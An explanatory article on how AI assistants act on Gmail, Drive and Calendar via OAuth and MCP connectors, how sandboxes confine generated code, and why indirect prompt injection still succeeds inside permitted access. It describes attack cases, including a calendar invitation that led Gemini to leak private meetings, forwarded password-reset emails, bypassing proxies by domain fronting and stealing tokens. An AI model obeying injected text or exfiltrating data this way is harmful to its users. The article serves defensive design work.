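# Sandboxing AI tools that call third-party platform APIs, and its limits against prompt injection

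## What happens when an AI assistant acts on someone's Gmail, Drive or Calendar?

AI assistants such as Claude and Gemini can read and change data that people keep with outside services, such as Gmail messages, Google Drive files and Google Calendar appointments. These assistants are agents, which here means language models that a program runs in a loop, carrying out the actions the model's output calls for and feeding the results back in. Developers often put agents in a sandbox, which is a boundary on the files, processes, network addresses and credentials that a program can reach. Software outside the program enforces this boundary, so the boundary does not depend on the program working correctly.

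Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, a weakness that ordinary programs lack. Someone can write instructions into an email, a document or a calendar invitation, and a model that reads the text may follow them. How much a sandbox helps depends on where the reading and writing take place, as the path of a single request shows.

### From the prompt to the calendar

The user types: "Read today's mail and put any meetings in my calendar."

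That sentence goes first to the harness, the program that builds the model's input, runs its tool calls and returns the results. Who controls the harness depends on the product. Claude.ai's harness runs on Anthropic's servers, while a command-line tool such as Google's Antigravity CLI runs on the user's computer, alongside the user's files.

The harness reaches the account through a platform API, a programming interface that lets outside software read or change the data a service holds. Gmail, Drive and Calendar each have one. To use it, the harness presents an OAuth token, a credential that lets it act on the user's account without the user's password. OAuth 2.0 is the standard procedure for issuing these tokens. As Google describes it, the user signs in, sees which permissions the software requests and agrees to some or all of them, and Google's authorization server then sends the software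 a token. Each permission is called a scope. A token works only within its scopes, so one for Calendar does not give access to the user's contacts. A Google token expires after about an hour. The harness then uses a longer-lived refresh token to get a new one, or the user has to sign in again.

Google's *Configure the Gmail MCP server* lists two scopes, `gmail.readonly` for reading mail and `gmail.compose` for writing it. *Configure the Calendar MCP server* lists three read-only scopes and a fourth, `calendar.events`, that also allows changes. In November 2026, Google's combined setup guide for all its Workspace products listed only the three read-only calendar scopes. A token with only those calendar scopes would let the assistant find meetings in the mail but not add them to the calendar.

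A connector sits between the harness and the platform API and turns tool calls into API requests. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Google describes as an open standard for letting AI models use tools on remote servers. An MCP server publishes a list of its tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. Google's *MCP Reference* describes such a server as a proxy between the service and the AI application. Google runs its own MCP server for each Workspace product, so in this example the connector is on Google's machines and under Google's control. Other people's connectors for the same services may run on the user's laptop or another company's server. Under MCP, the application that contains the harness is called the host, and it is responsible for security policies and the user's consent.

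To start a request, the harness combines the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the descriptions of the available tools and the user's sentence. It sends this text to the machine that runs the model, usually a server belonging to the model's provider. The model produces text and has no connection to Gmail itself. Some of that text takes the form of a tool call, a structured request with a tool's name and arguments.

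The first tool call is a search named `search_threads`. Its argument might be `newer_than:1d`, which in Gmail's search syntax means mail less than a day old. The harness receives the call and can refuse it, pass it on or ask the user first. *Tools* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol specification, recommends but does not require that a person always be able to deny a call. If the call goes ahead, the harness attaches the OAuth token in a header and sends the request to Google, so the token never has to appear in the model's input.

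Google's server checks the token, searches the mailbox and returns a list of up to 20 threads by default. According to Google's *MCP Tools Reference* for Gmail, each entry has the sender, the subject and a snippet, but not the full body. The harness adds the list to the model's input and runs the model again. The next tool calls are to `get_thread`, one for each thread that may contain a meeting. According to its entry in the *MCP Tools Reference*, this tool returns the complete text of every message in the thread, in both plain and HTML form, unless the call specifies otherwise. That text also goes into the model's input.

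Suppose a colleague named Ariel has proposed a budget review for Monday at ten. The model's next output is then a tool call like this one:

```json
{
  "name": "create_event",
  "arguments": {
    "summary": "Budget review with Ariel",
    "startTime": "2026-12-07T10:00:00",
    "endTime": "2026-12-07T11:00:00"
  }
}
```

Google's *MCP Tools Reference* for Calendar marks only these three arguments as required. The many optional ones include a free-text description and a list of attendees. The harness wraps the call in an MCP message, attaches the token and sends it to Google's Calendar server, which creates the event and returns a record of it with an identifier and a link. The harness adds the record to the model's input and runs the model one last time, and the user reads that the budget review is in the calendar.

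*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop in general form. The agent receives its prompts and may look up reference documents or reason in writing about what to do. It then produces a tool call, has it executed, takes in the result and repeats the loop. Nothing in the loop is specific to Google. With a Drive connector, the calls would be `search_files` and `read_file_content`.

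Google's servers do nearly all the work on the account, such as reading the mailbox or writing the event, while the agent's computer sends short requests and gets text back. Since the July 2026 revision of MCP, a server can process a request without relying on any protocol-level state from earlier ones, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts the protocol. A request to the Calendar server contains the tool's name, the arguments, the token and some details about the client software, but no record of why the model produced the call. Before actions Google classes as sensitive, such as sending an email or changing a shared event, its server can return a request for the user's approval instead of a result.

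### Where a stranger's text comes in

Anyone who knows a Gmail address can send mail to it. Suppose one of today's messages comes from an attacker and contains, along with ordinary content, instructions for an AI assistant to do something the user never wanted, such as put details of the user's other appointments where the attacker can see them. The attacker neither has nor needs access to the user's computer, the harness or the Google account.

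The attacker's text enters the model's input at two points. The subject line and snippet arrive with the search result, before the agent has fetched any full message, and the body arrives with the result of `get_thread`. If the harness keeps tool results in the input, the text remains there each time the model runs again for this request, including the run that produces the call to `create_event`.

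This is indirect prompt injection, where the instructions are in content the model reads, not in what the user types. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions into the assistant's own input to override the developer's. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) traces the direct form to work by Perez and Ribeiro in 2022 and the indirect form to Greshake and colleagues in 2023. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) illustrates the distinction with a similar test, in which the injected text is in the body of an email and the user's query is clean. The direct form matters less for a personal mail assistant, because the person typing already owns the mailbox.

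A malicious email can also come from inside the organisation. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) describes an agent that reads an outsider's email while summarising an inbox, and a second case in which an insider sends an email with the same instruction. A rule that distrusts only external senders would miss the second email. Users also cannot rely on noticing the injected text. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected, 27 dealt with injections designed to escape notice, some buried in long stretches of legitimate material and some in formats that a person would not read.

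The more services an agent can use, the more an attacker's text can affect. *ISOLATEGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) describes a user who has connected a mail app and a cloud drive so that the assistant can attach files to replies. The model's input includes descriptions of both apps, and the model can pass information between them in order to find and attach a file. An attacker could use the same arrangement to get sensitive documents out of the drive by sending a malicious email. In this scenario both apps are honest, and the harmful text reaches the model through the mail app.

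### One stream of text

The user intends the request as an instruction and the email as material to work on. The harness may mark this difference with separators or labels around each part of the input, but the model receives everything as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) points out that trusted instructions and outside data pass through the same layers of the network, with no hard boundary between them in the architecture.

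Older computer systems have had the same problem. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller who whistled the right tones could give commands to the network. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) recounts that a new signalling system, standard by the 1980s, stopped this by sending commands over a separate channel.

SQL injection is a similar attack on databases. An attacker enters database commands in a field meant for ordinary data, such as a name, and the database executes them. Programmers now prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep commands and data separate so that the database engine cannot execute data as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against expecting a similar fix for language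 models. Programmers can enforce the separation in a database because its engine has a defined category of commands, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far and has no built-in category of "instruction" to enforce. On this view, programmers may never be able to prevent prompt injection as completely as they can SQL injection.

The argument rests on how current models work, and it allows for considerable improvement, though not a cure. Developers can train a model to give priority to the system prompt and the user, or mark outside text as data, and David C accepts that such measures make attacks harder. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly describes separators, role labels and written warnings as good engineering practice but not a security boundary. Some researchers are trying to build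 a separation between instructions and data into the model itself. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* lists several attempts, including models that represent the two differently from the first layer on and models that use incompatible sets of tokens for them. If one of these worked reliably, the pessimistic forecast would need revising. The same paper cites 2025 measurements by Zverev and colleagues, which found that the separation is not reliable in the models in use.

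Not every hostile email succeeds. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* distinguishes between an injection being present in the input and the model acting on it. A model can read the attacker's text and still do nothing except add Ariel's budget review to the calendar, but the user has no guarantee that it will.

### A boundary around the agent

*Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026), from The Hacker News, describes an attack demonstrated by Miggo Security, a security company. The attacker sent the target a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. The instructions had no effect until the target asked Gemini about the day's meetings. Gemini then read the invitation with the rest of the calendar, created a new event, wrote a summary of the target's private meetings into it and gave the target a harmless answer. In many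 company set-ups, the attacker could open the new event and read the summary. Miggo reported the flaw before publishing, and the attack no longer works. Reading and creating events are ordinary actions for a calendar assistant, but Gemini failed to separate a stranger's text from the user's wishes.

Google warns of such attacks in the setup instructions for its connectors. It tells developers to screen prompts and responses for injections, and tells users to review every action and avoid having the assistant process material from unverified sources. That last piece of advice is hard to reconcile with the assistant's purpose, because the user asked for all of today's mail, which can include messages from unverified senders.

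Google Cloud has a different first recommendation for coding agents, which often run on a person's own workstation with all of that person's privileges. It recommends running them in a constrained environment where possible, such as a cloud workstation with no internet access and no administrator rights. This sandbox would keep a hijacked agent away from the files on the user's laptop and from most of the network. A mail assistant, however, still needs a route to Google's servers and a token that opens the mailbox and the calendar. The attacker's text arrives by that permitted route, in a mail the user told the agent to read, and a harmful tool call would leave by the same route.

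## What do sandboxes for AI tools isolate, and how?

In the mail-and-calendar task, Google's servers do the work on the account, so a sandbox on the agent's side has little to contain. But many assistants also write and run programs. If one of today's emails contains a conference timetable with sixty sessions, the model may write a short script to convert the times to the user's time zone, and the harness then runs it. If an attacker's email has influenced the model, the same script might also search the disk for passwords or send files to an outside address.

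Sandboxes for AI tools mostly isolate programs such as scripts. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, describes a different type of sandbox for each of three products. The chat assistant claude.ai runs code in a container on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code, a programming tool on the user's own computer, uses a sandbox that the operating system enforces. Claude Cowork, a desktop assistant for office work, uses a virtual machine. Anthropic matched the type of sandbox to the user. A developer can usually judge whether a shell command is dangerous, but most office workers can't, so Cowork needed a boundary that doesn't depend on the user's judgement.

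### A second kernel

Programs open files, start other programs and use the network by making system calls to the kernel, the core of the operating system. An ordinary container gives a program its own view of files and processes, but the program still makes its system calls to the host computer's kernel. A bug in that kernel can let the program escape the container and take control of the host.

gVisor, an open-source sandbox, puts a second kernel between the program and the host. This kernel, the Sentry, runs as an ordinary program and has its own implementation of Linux's file system, memory management, networking and process handling. gVisor intercepts each system call, and the Sentry carries it out. A script that asks for its process number, for example, gets one from the Sentry's own list, and the host kernel never receives the request. Some requests do need the host, such as reading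 a file stored there. For these the Sentry makes a small set of system calls of its own, and a helper process, the Gofer, gives it access to the container's files. To break out, an attacker would have to exploit both the Sentry and the host kernel, which share no code.

A program in gVisor can't use kernel features that the Sentry lacks, and some programs run more slowly. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, a sandboxed program can still read and write the files inside its container and make network connections. Whoever runs the container has to restrict the network separately.

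On claude.ai, the gVisor container's files last only for the session. The timetable script would run on Anthropic's servers, so it couldn't touch the user's laptop, but Claude also couldn't use a folder on the laptop when the user wanted it to. With this design, Anthropic mainly has to protect its own infrastructure and keep customers isolated from each other. Its engineers spent most of their review effort on the parts they had built around gVisor, because gVisor itself had already withstood years of attacks.

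Saboo and Dong (2026), of Google, describe a stricter sandbox in *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit*. In their example, a customer-support agent that handles refunds writes a Python script to calculate a deduction. The script runs in gVisor with no network access, 64 megabytes of memory, a tenth of a processor core and a five-second time limit. This suits a calculation, which needs nothing from outside, and the timetable script could run the same way. If the script tried to read `/etc/passwd`, the system's list of user accounts, it would get the container's own copy, which reveals nothing about the host. Saboo and Dong describe this less exactly, as gVisor blocking the attempt.

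The refund happens outside this sandbox. The agent writes the amount to a database, so restrictions on the Python script can't prevent a refund of $10,000 on a $149 order. Saboo and Dong therefore add two other layers. The agent signs every database write with its own key, and a gateway checks prompts and database queries against fixed rules. The signature shows which agent wrote a record and whether anyone altered it later. But a tricked agent would sign the wrong refund too, so the gateway has to stop it.

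### Rules enforced by the operating system

Claude Code needs the developer's own files and tools, so Anthropic couldn't move it to a remote server. At first it asked the user before every write, command or network connection. Users soon paid less attention to these requests, so Anthropic added a sandbox in which most commands can run without a prompt. Seatbelt, which is part of macOS, enforces the sandbox's restrictions there. On Linux, Claude Code uses bubblewrap, a small program that starts another program with a restricted view of the machine. The restrictions also apply to any programs that a sandboxed command starts.

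Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes the sandbox's default settings. A sandboxed command can write only in the current project's folder and has no direct network access. It can read almost the whole computer, including the usual locations of cloud passwords and SSH keys (which give access to other machines), unless the user blocks them. It also inherits the harness's environment variables, which often hold credentials.

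File and network limits depend on each other, as Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains. A script could send any key it can read over an open network or, if the file system is open, alter a program that later runs outside the sandbox and use that program's network access. For a similar reason, the sandbox stops commands from changing Claude Code's settings files.

This kind of sandbox starts quickly and adds little overhead, but the sandboxed program still makes its system calls directly to the host kernel. The gVisor project describes such a program as one system call away from taking over the host, if a permitted call has a bug it can exploit. In Anthropic's experience, though, the established sandboxing tools held up, and the flaws were in the software its own engineers had built around them. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three vulnerabilities in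 which Claude Code acted on material in a project folder before asking whether the user trusted that folder. An attacker who had prepared the folder could get a command to run at start-up. Anthropic fixed the vulnerabilities by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading the folder's settings.

The sandbox also has deliberate exceptions. Docker, a common tool for running containers, doesn't work inside it, so developers who need Docker have to exempt it. When the sandbox blocks a command, Claude can ask the user for permission to rerun it outside. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it. An administrator can turn off these retries and prevent Claude Code from starting without a sandbox, but developers can still exempt commands in their own settings. On Windows, the sandbox works only inside WSL2, Microsoft's Linux environment.

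For someone who uses Claude Code to handle mail, these exceptions matter less than the sandbox's exclusion of MCP tools. The sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start. A call to `create_event` never passes through Seatbelt or bubblewrap, so only the harness's permission rules apply to it.

### The egress proxy

A sandboxed program often needs some network access, for example to download a software library. A relay called an egress proxy can provide it. In Claude Code, the sandboxed program can reach the internet only through a local channel to this proxy. The program sends the name of the host it needs, and the proxy checks the name against an allowlist. The list starts empty, and the harness prompts the user about each new host unless an administrator has fixed the list. The program can't change the proxy's rules because the proxy runs outside the sandbox.

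The proxy in Claude Code checks only the hostname. Most traffic is encrypted, and the proxy doesn't decrypt it, so it can't distinguish a download from an upload to the same host. Anthropic also warns of domain fronting, in which a program gives the proxy a permitted hostname but names a different host inside the encrypted traffic. Some hosting services deliver such requests to the second host.

An organisation can instead use a proxy that decrypts the traffic. It installs the proxy's certificate inside the sandbox, so programs there accept the proxy as the other end of the encrypted connection. The proxy can then apply rules to the content and keep a log, though it gains access to everything the programs send. In Cowork, Anthropic added a decrypting proxy for traffic to its own API after files had left through an address on the allowlist.

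An allowlist may not cover the assistant's connectors. Anthropic's *Security and data handling*, a guide to the government edition of its products, says that the desktop application calls connectors from outside the sandbox and that the allowlist doesn't govern their traffic. If an administrator left the list empty, software downloads and most web fetches would stop, but a mail connector would still work.

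### The virtual machine, and what moved out of it

A virtual machine has its own operating system, including a separate kernel. A hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine, keeps this guest system apart from the host. gVisor's developers call virtual machines the gold standard of isolation but list two drawbacks: each one reserves memory and has to start a full copy of Linux.

In the first version of Cowork, the whole agent ran inside a Linux virtual machine on the user's computer. The only host files it could access were those in a folder the user had chosen and in Claude's settings folder. The user's credentials stayed in the host's keychain, the operating system's protected store for passwords. Users and administrators could limit damage within the chosen folder by making it read-only or by allowing changes but not deletions. A link inside a shared folder can point to a file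 elsewhere on the disk, so the software has to work out where the link leads before it checks whether that location is permitted.

This version of Cowork also had no process for granting exceptions to the sandbox. Claude Code has one, which runs outside the sandbox and decides for each command whether the sandbox applies. A persuasive injection or a tired user can lead it to make the wrong choice.

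However, if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork didn't work at all, and Claude couldn't help the user find the fault. Anthropic therefore moved the agent loop onto the host but kept generated code and shell commands inside the virtual machine. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, if the virtual machine fails now, Claude can still use its file and web tools, but shell commands return an error until the virtual machine recovers.

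Anthropic also moved local MCP servers, the connectors that run on the user's computer, out of the virtual machine. They had been hard to audit inside it, and updates to it could break them. Some could never have run inside it because they had to communicate with other programs on the host, such as a database. Anthropic now treats local MCP servers like any other software a user installs, and a company's administrators can turn them off.

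The virtual machine still confines the code that Claude writes, including the timetable script, so Anthropic says that moving the agent loop had little effect on security. The effect is larger for file access and web fetches, because checks in the desktop application now control which folders Claude can open with its file tools and which websites it can fetch. A bug in these checks could expose files that the hypervisor used to keep out of reach.

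The local MCP servers lost more protection. They run as ordinary programs under the user's own account, so a badly written or malicious mail connector could read any file the user can. The user relies on the choice of connectors, the administrator's settings and, for individual actions, the approval prompts for protection. Remote connectors such as Google's never ran in the virtual machine, so the move didn't affect them.

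Isolation also hides activity from endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which many companies install to monitor programs on each computer for signs of an attack. Cowork's virtual machine appears to this software as a single process whose contents it can't inspect. Administrators can collect event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring. According to its architecture overview, Cowork's activity also doesn't appear in the company's audit logs.

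Anthropic has since begun to move Cowork off the user's computer. According to Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*, tasks can run on the company's servers, and in the newest version of Claude they run only there. These tasks continue after the user closes the laptop, but Claude can reach local folders and local MCP servers only while the desktop application is open and connected.

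### Keeping tokens away from generated code

A script can steal an OAuth token stored in the same sandbox, whatever type of sandbox it is. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes this weakness in an early design of Managed Agents, a service that runs agents on Anthropic's servers for other companies. The harness, the credentials and the generated code shared one container, so an attacker only had to get Claude to read its own environment variables. The attacker could then use the stolen tokens to start new sessions without the original restrictions.

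The new design keeps the OAuth tokens in a vault, a protected store outside the sandbox. Each tool call from the model goes to a proxy with a token that identifies the session. The proxy fetches the matching OAuth token from the vault and makes the request to the outside service. Neither the harness nor the sandbox handles the OAuth token. If this proxy handled the calendar task, the call to `create_event` would leave the harness without a Google credential, and the proxy would add one before sending the request to Google.

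The web version of Claude Code uses a similar proxy for Git, which developers use to store and share code. The Git program inside the sandbox uses a limited credential to authenticate to the proxy. The proxy checks what each request would do, for instance whether it changes only the branch (line of development) set for that session, before attaching the real token and contacting GitHub. According to Anthropic, the user's Git credentials and signing keys therefore never enter the sandbox.

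On a user's own computer, the operating system can protect the tokens. The government edition of Claude's desktop application encrypts most connector tokens with a service built into macOS or Windows. On Windows and Linux, however, Anthropic notes that the application leaves sign-ins to servers that come with a plugin unencrypted.

The redesign of Managed Agents also made the service faster. Previously, every session waited for a container to start, even if it never ran code. Now the harness starts a container only when the model needs one. The median wait for the first piece of output fell by about 60%, and the 95th-percentile wait fell by more than 90%. A container crash also no longer ends the session, because the harness reports it to the model as a failed tool call and can start a new container.

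A vault prevents a token from being stolen but not from being misused, because the proxy attaches the OAuth token to harmful `create_event` calls as well as wanted ones.

### Code that calls several services

So far, the generated code has run inside a sandbox and the tool calls outside it. In Code Mode, a method from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, the model writes code that makes the calls. In *Code Mode*, a post from September 2025, Varda and Pai argue that models write code better than they make tool calls because they have seen far more real code than tool calls in training. Code can also pass the result of one call directly to the next without sending everything through the model.

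In Code Mode, Cloudflare's software converts the list of tools from each MCP server into a programming interface in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript. The model gets a single tool, which runs code written for that interface. The code runs in an isolate, a separate instance of the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. The isolate has no internet access, but it has bindings, which are ready-made objects whose functions stand for the permitted tools. When the code calls one of these functions, a supervising program outside the isolate adds the access token to the request and forwards it to the MCP server.

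For the mail task, a script could fetch today's messages, discard the newsletters and return the rest. The discarded messages would never enter the model's input, so instructions hidden in them couldn't influence the model. The protection is partial, because the model still has to read any message that might propose a meeting.

Bindings also make it easier to limit what the code can do. A proxy that filters web requests has to interpret every address, header and parameter correctly to decide whether a request is harmless. Varda, Pai and Gupta find it simpler to offer only the functions the agent needs (*Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster*, Cloudflare, March 2026). For example, if a calendar binding could create events but had no field for attendees, no script could use it to invite an outsider.

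Varda and colleagues report that an isolate starts in a few milliseconds and needs a few megabytes of memory, while a container needs hundreds of milliseconds and hundreds of megabytes. Cloudflare can therefore create a new isolate for each piece of code and discard it afterwards. However, Varda and colleagues acknowledge that security bugs are more common in the JavaScript engine than in hypervisors. Cloudflare adds a second layer of sandboxing and installs security fixes for the engine within hours.

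A service can also use Code Mode on its own side. Carey's *Code Mode*, a later post with the same main title, describes a connector that covers all of Cloudflare's more than 2,500 API operations with two tools, `search` and `execute`. Their descriptions take up about 1,000 tokens of the model's input, while a separate tool for every operation would need 1.17 million. However, this design makes tool calls harder to check before they run, because reading a setting and deleting it can both appear as a call to `execute`, and the checker has to examine the code to tell them apart.

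Another proposed approach gives every tool call its own sandbox. In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that containers and virtual machines confine a tool's useful effects along with its harmful ones. A sandbox around a whole tool server avoids this, but it applies one fixed policy to every request. They saw an agent using Claude 4.5 Haiku take two steps that were each reasonable by themselves: it copied a settings file containing a secret key into a new project, then published the project at the user's request.

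In their design, a tool's developer puts a small sandbox around each file or network operation in the code. The user's software sends rules for each call along with its arguments. An automated analysis of the code checks that the developer hasn't left any operation unprotected. Adam and colleagues tried a prototype on an existing MCP server and found unprotected operations. The method needs the developer's cooperation, so a Gmail user couldn't impose it on Google's servers. For a remote server, it also needs proof that the server is running the analyzed code.

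### Test accounts, dry runs and drafts

The methods above restrict what a program can reach. Developers can also let an agent run freely but prevent or delay the real effects of its actions. This is often more useful for a mail assistant because it applies to the tool calls themselves.

The simplest sandbox is a test account. The developer opens a spare Google account, fills it with invented messages and appointments, and gives the connector a token for that account only. Anthropic recommends trying connectors from outside its reviewed directory on fake data first. A connector may do things that its description omits. Adam and colleagues give the example of a file-writing tool that also reports each use to a metrics service. A successful test doesn't guarantee that a remote connector will keep behaving the same way, because its owner can change it at any time after the user has approved it.

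A simulated API is a program that stands in for the real service. Saboo and Dong do this for one part of their refund demonstration, replacing Google's signing service with a local key so that readers can run everything without a cloud account. A simulated calendar would accept the call to `create_event` and return an invented identifier and link without creating an event. A simulation is useful only if it behaves enough like the real service, including its errors and the notifications it sends to other people.

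A dry run uses real data but makes no changes. The assistant would read the actual mailbox, and the harness would list the events the assistant was about to create instead of sending the calls to create them. A similar Cloudflare feature for files lets generated code plan a group of edits before applying them. If an edit fails, the software undoes those already made.

Cloudflare can undo those edits because it controls the storage. But sending an email puts a copy on the recipient's mail server, which often belongs to another organisation, and the sender can't delete that copy. Gmail's "Undo send" button works only because Gmail waits a few seconds before sending. A user can delete a calendar event, but the deletion comes too late if an attacker has already read private details in it, as could have happened in the attack Miggo demonstrated on Gemini.

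Limiting an AI tool to drafting emails stops it before sending, which can't be undone. Google's Gmail connector has a `create_draft` tool, which saves a message in the user's account and returns only its identifier. In July 2026, DragApp's *Gmail MCP Server*, a guide from a software company, reported that the connector had no tool for sending, so a person had to open the draft and send it. Google may add one, since its approval requests already cover sending an email. The protection also depends on the person reading the draft and checking its recipients before sending it.

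The table applies each construction to the mail-and-calendar example, including the timetable script.

| Construction | What it stops | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| gVisor container | The script attacking the host's kernel or reading files outside the container | Files and network addresses that the operator has made available; calls to Gmail and Calendar |
| Operating-system sandbox (Claude Code's defaults) | The script changing files outside the project or connecting directly to the internet | Reading most files on the computer; calls to Gmail and Calendar |
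| Virtual machine (Cowork's current design) | The script reaching files outside the shared folders | The contents of writable shared folders; connectors and file tools, which run outside |
| Egress proxy with an allowlist | The script sending mail text to a host that isn't on the list | Data sent to a permitted host; connector traffic that bypasses the proxy |
| Credential vault | The script stealing the OAuth token | Harmful calls that the proxy makes with the token |
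| Isolate with bindings | The script using the internet, or any mail or calendar function it wasn't given | Harmful use of the functions it was given |
| Test account or simulated API | Any effect on the real mailbox and calendar | Everything, once the user connects the real account |
| Dry run | New events appearing before someone has checked them | Reading private mail; harmful events that the checker approves |
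| Draft without a send tool | An email leaving before the user presses send | Reading private mail; creating calendar events |

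## Why can an injected instruction do harm while the sandbox holds?

A sandbox usually sets the same limits for every request, but each request needs only a small part of the access those limits allow. An attacker's injected text can cause the tool to use the rest of that access without exceeding the limits.

### The permitted set

Write *N*(*t*) for the set of tool calls that a task *t* needs. The user grants permissions before knowing which tasks will come up, so the permitted set *P* has to include the calls for all of them:

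*N*(*t*₁) ∪ *N*(*t*₂) ∪ *N*(*t*₃) ∪ … ⊆ *P*

Suppose every tool call passes through one checkpoint, which allows only calls in *P*. This is stricter than most real products, where connector calls bypass the sandbox. *A sandbox is not a tool policy*, published by Arcjet, which sells checks on agent actions, also describes this gap.

Even the strict checkpoint tests only whether a call is in *P*. It doesn't test whether the present task needs the call, or whether the user or a stranger prompted it. If injected text leads the model to produce a sequence of calls, and each of them is in *P*, the whole sequence runs. With *L*(*s*) for the loss that a sequence *s* causes, the limit on the damage is:

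worst loss = the largest *L*(*s*) over all sequences *s* of calls from *P*

The task *t* doesn't appear in this formula, so a request to summarize the morning's mail has the same worst case as a request that uses every permission, if summarizing the mail brings hostile text into the model's input.

Suppose an assistant may read any of the 20,000 messages in a mailbox and send mail to any address. Its permitted set contains a read call for each message and a send call for every combination of address and text. The user asks it to go through today's 30 messages and answer Ariel, which takes 30 reads and one send. The task doesn't need the other 19,970 messages or any address except Ariel's. But the user can't permanently withdraw the unused permissions, because tomorrow they may ask the assistant to find a plumber's invoice from three years ago and forward it to a new accountant.

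Suppose one of the 30 messages comes from an attacker. In the worst case, the assistant reads all 20,000 messages and sends them to the attacker, who gets over 600 times as many messages as the task involved. If each message is sent separately, this takes 40,000 calls, all in *P*.

A cap on the number of calls would limit how much an attacker could steal, but the attacker may want only one message. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025) imagines someone emailing the assistant a request to forward the user's password-reset messages and then delete them. Many websites let people reset a password by email, so the attacker could also get into accounts for which the assistant never had a token.

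David C, writing for the National Cyber Security Centre, presents the same limit as a rule that developers should assume the worst that an attacker with direct access to the tools could do. This worst case is an upper bound. An injected email may do less harm because it works only if the model makes the calls, and the model may ignore the email or stop halfway.

A better checkpoint would ask whether the user had authorised each call. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) expresses the difference in a formula:

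violation = Execute(*c*) ∧ ¬Permitted_U(*c* | earlier steps)

Here *U* is the user's request. A violation occurs when a call *c* runs although neither the request nor the legitimate steps so far authorise it. "Permitted" in this formula is much narrower than membership in *P*. Sending an old invoice to a stranger is in *P*, but it is a violation if the user asked only for a reply to Ariel.

The narrower test is hard to apply because an assistant needs outside text to do its work. In the paper's example, a user asks the assistant to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The assistant has to take the file's identifier from a search result and use it in the next call. The same result might also contain a request to send a copy to someone else. The identifier fills in a detail of what the user wanted, but the extra request adds a recipient the user never named. Some designs narrow the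 permitted set for each task, but they need a way to separate these two kinds of influence.

Spare permissions can cause trouble without an attacker too. When several tools can do a job, agents often choose one with more authority than the job needs, especially after another tool has failed. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) added each tool's privilege level to its description and tested eight models in 544 scenarios. The labels cut over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant information in the same format had no such effect. But the labels only influence the model's choice, and the powerful tool is still in *P*, so Parkinson and colleagues recommend using them alongside enforcement, not in place of it.

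### The confused deputy

Programs misused legitimate authority on behalf of outsiders long before language models existed. Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes a case from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler there and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics about its own use, and Tymshare had given it permission to save them in a system folder. That folder also held the company's billing records.

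One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The customer had no permission to change that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's permission, which was valid, and allowed the write.

The compiler was confused, in Hardy's sense, because its authority came from two sources. It was supposed to use Tymshare's authority for the statistics and the customer's for the debugging output, but it could not specify to the operating system which one it was using. Hardy notes that the code was correct when written and became wrong only when Tymshare added the extra permission. Further rules made matters worse, and by Hardy's last count, the conditions for a program to open a file contained fourteen logical operators. Tymshare then added a way for a program to switch between its two authorities, but some programs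 soon needed more than two.

Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and gives permission to use it. The customer would hand the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would use its own capability for the statistics. A customer who had no capability for the billing file couldn't pass one on.

A mail assistant is in much the same position as the compiler. It can read a mailbox that a stranger can't, and Google's server checks the assistant's token. Hardy's solution helps less here because the model chooses which capability to use for each call, whereas the compiler's programmers could decide this in advance for each line of code. The model's input also mixes the user's words with the stranger's, so a model that holds capabilities for the mailbox and for outgoing mail can still use both to carry out the stranger's instructions.

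David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to limit the damage instead of waiting for a fix. In the same post, he recommends a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes someone's text, it should have only that person's privileges. A stranger can send the user mail but can't open the inbox, so an assistant reading the stranger's mail couldn't open the rest of the inbox. The rule would prevent the theft of the 20,000 messages, but it would also prevent the assistant from checking a stranger's proposed meeting time against the user's calendar, which is often why the user wanted an assistant.

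### The lethal trifecta

Willison calls an especially dangerous combination of abilities the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The untrusted content carries the attacker's instructions, the private data is what the attacker steals, and the outside channel sends it to the attacker. If any of the three is missing, this kind of theft fails.

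The assistant with 20,000 messages has all three with only two tools. Reading mail gives it private data and untrusted content, and sending mail lets it pass data to outsiders. Willison points to a single connector for the code-sharing site GitHub that also combined all three. It could read public bug reports, which anyone can write, access private code, and publish proposed changes.

Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found such attacks since April 2023, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which stolen data could leave. These fixes don't protect people who combine connectors from several companies, because the combination can have all three abilities again even if each vendor has made its own product safe.

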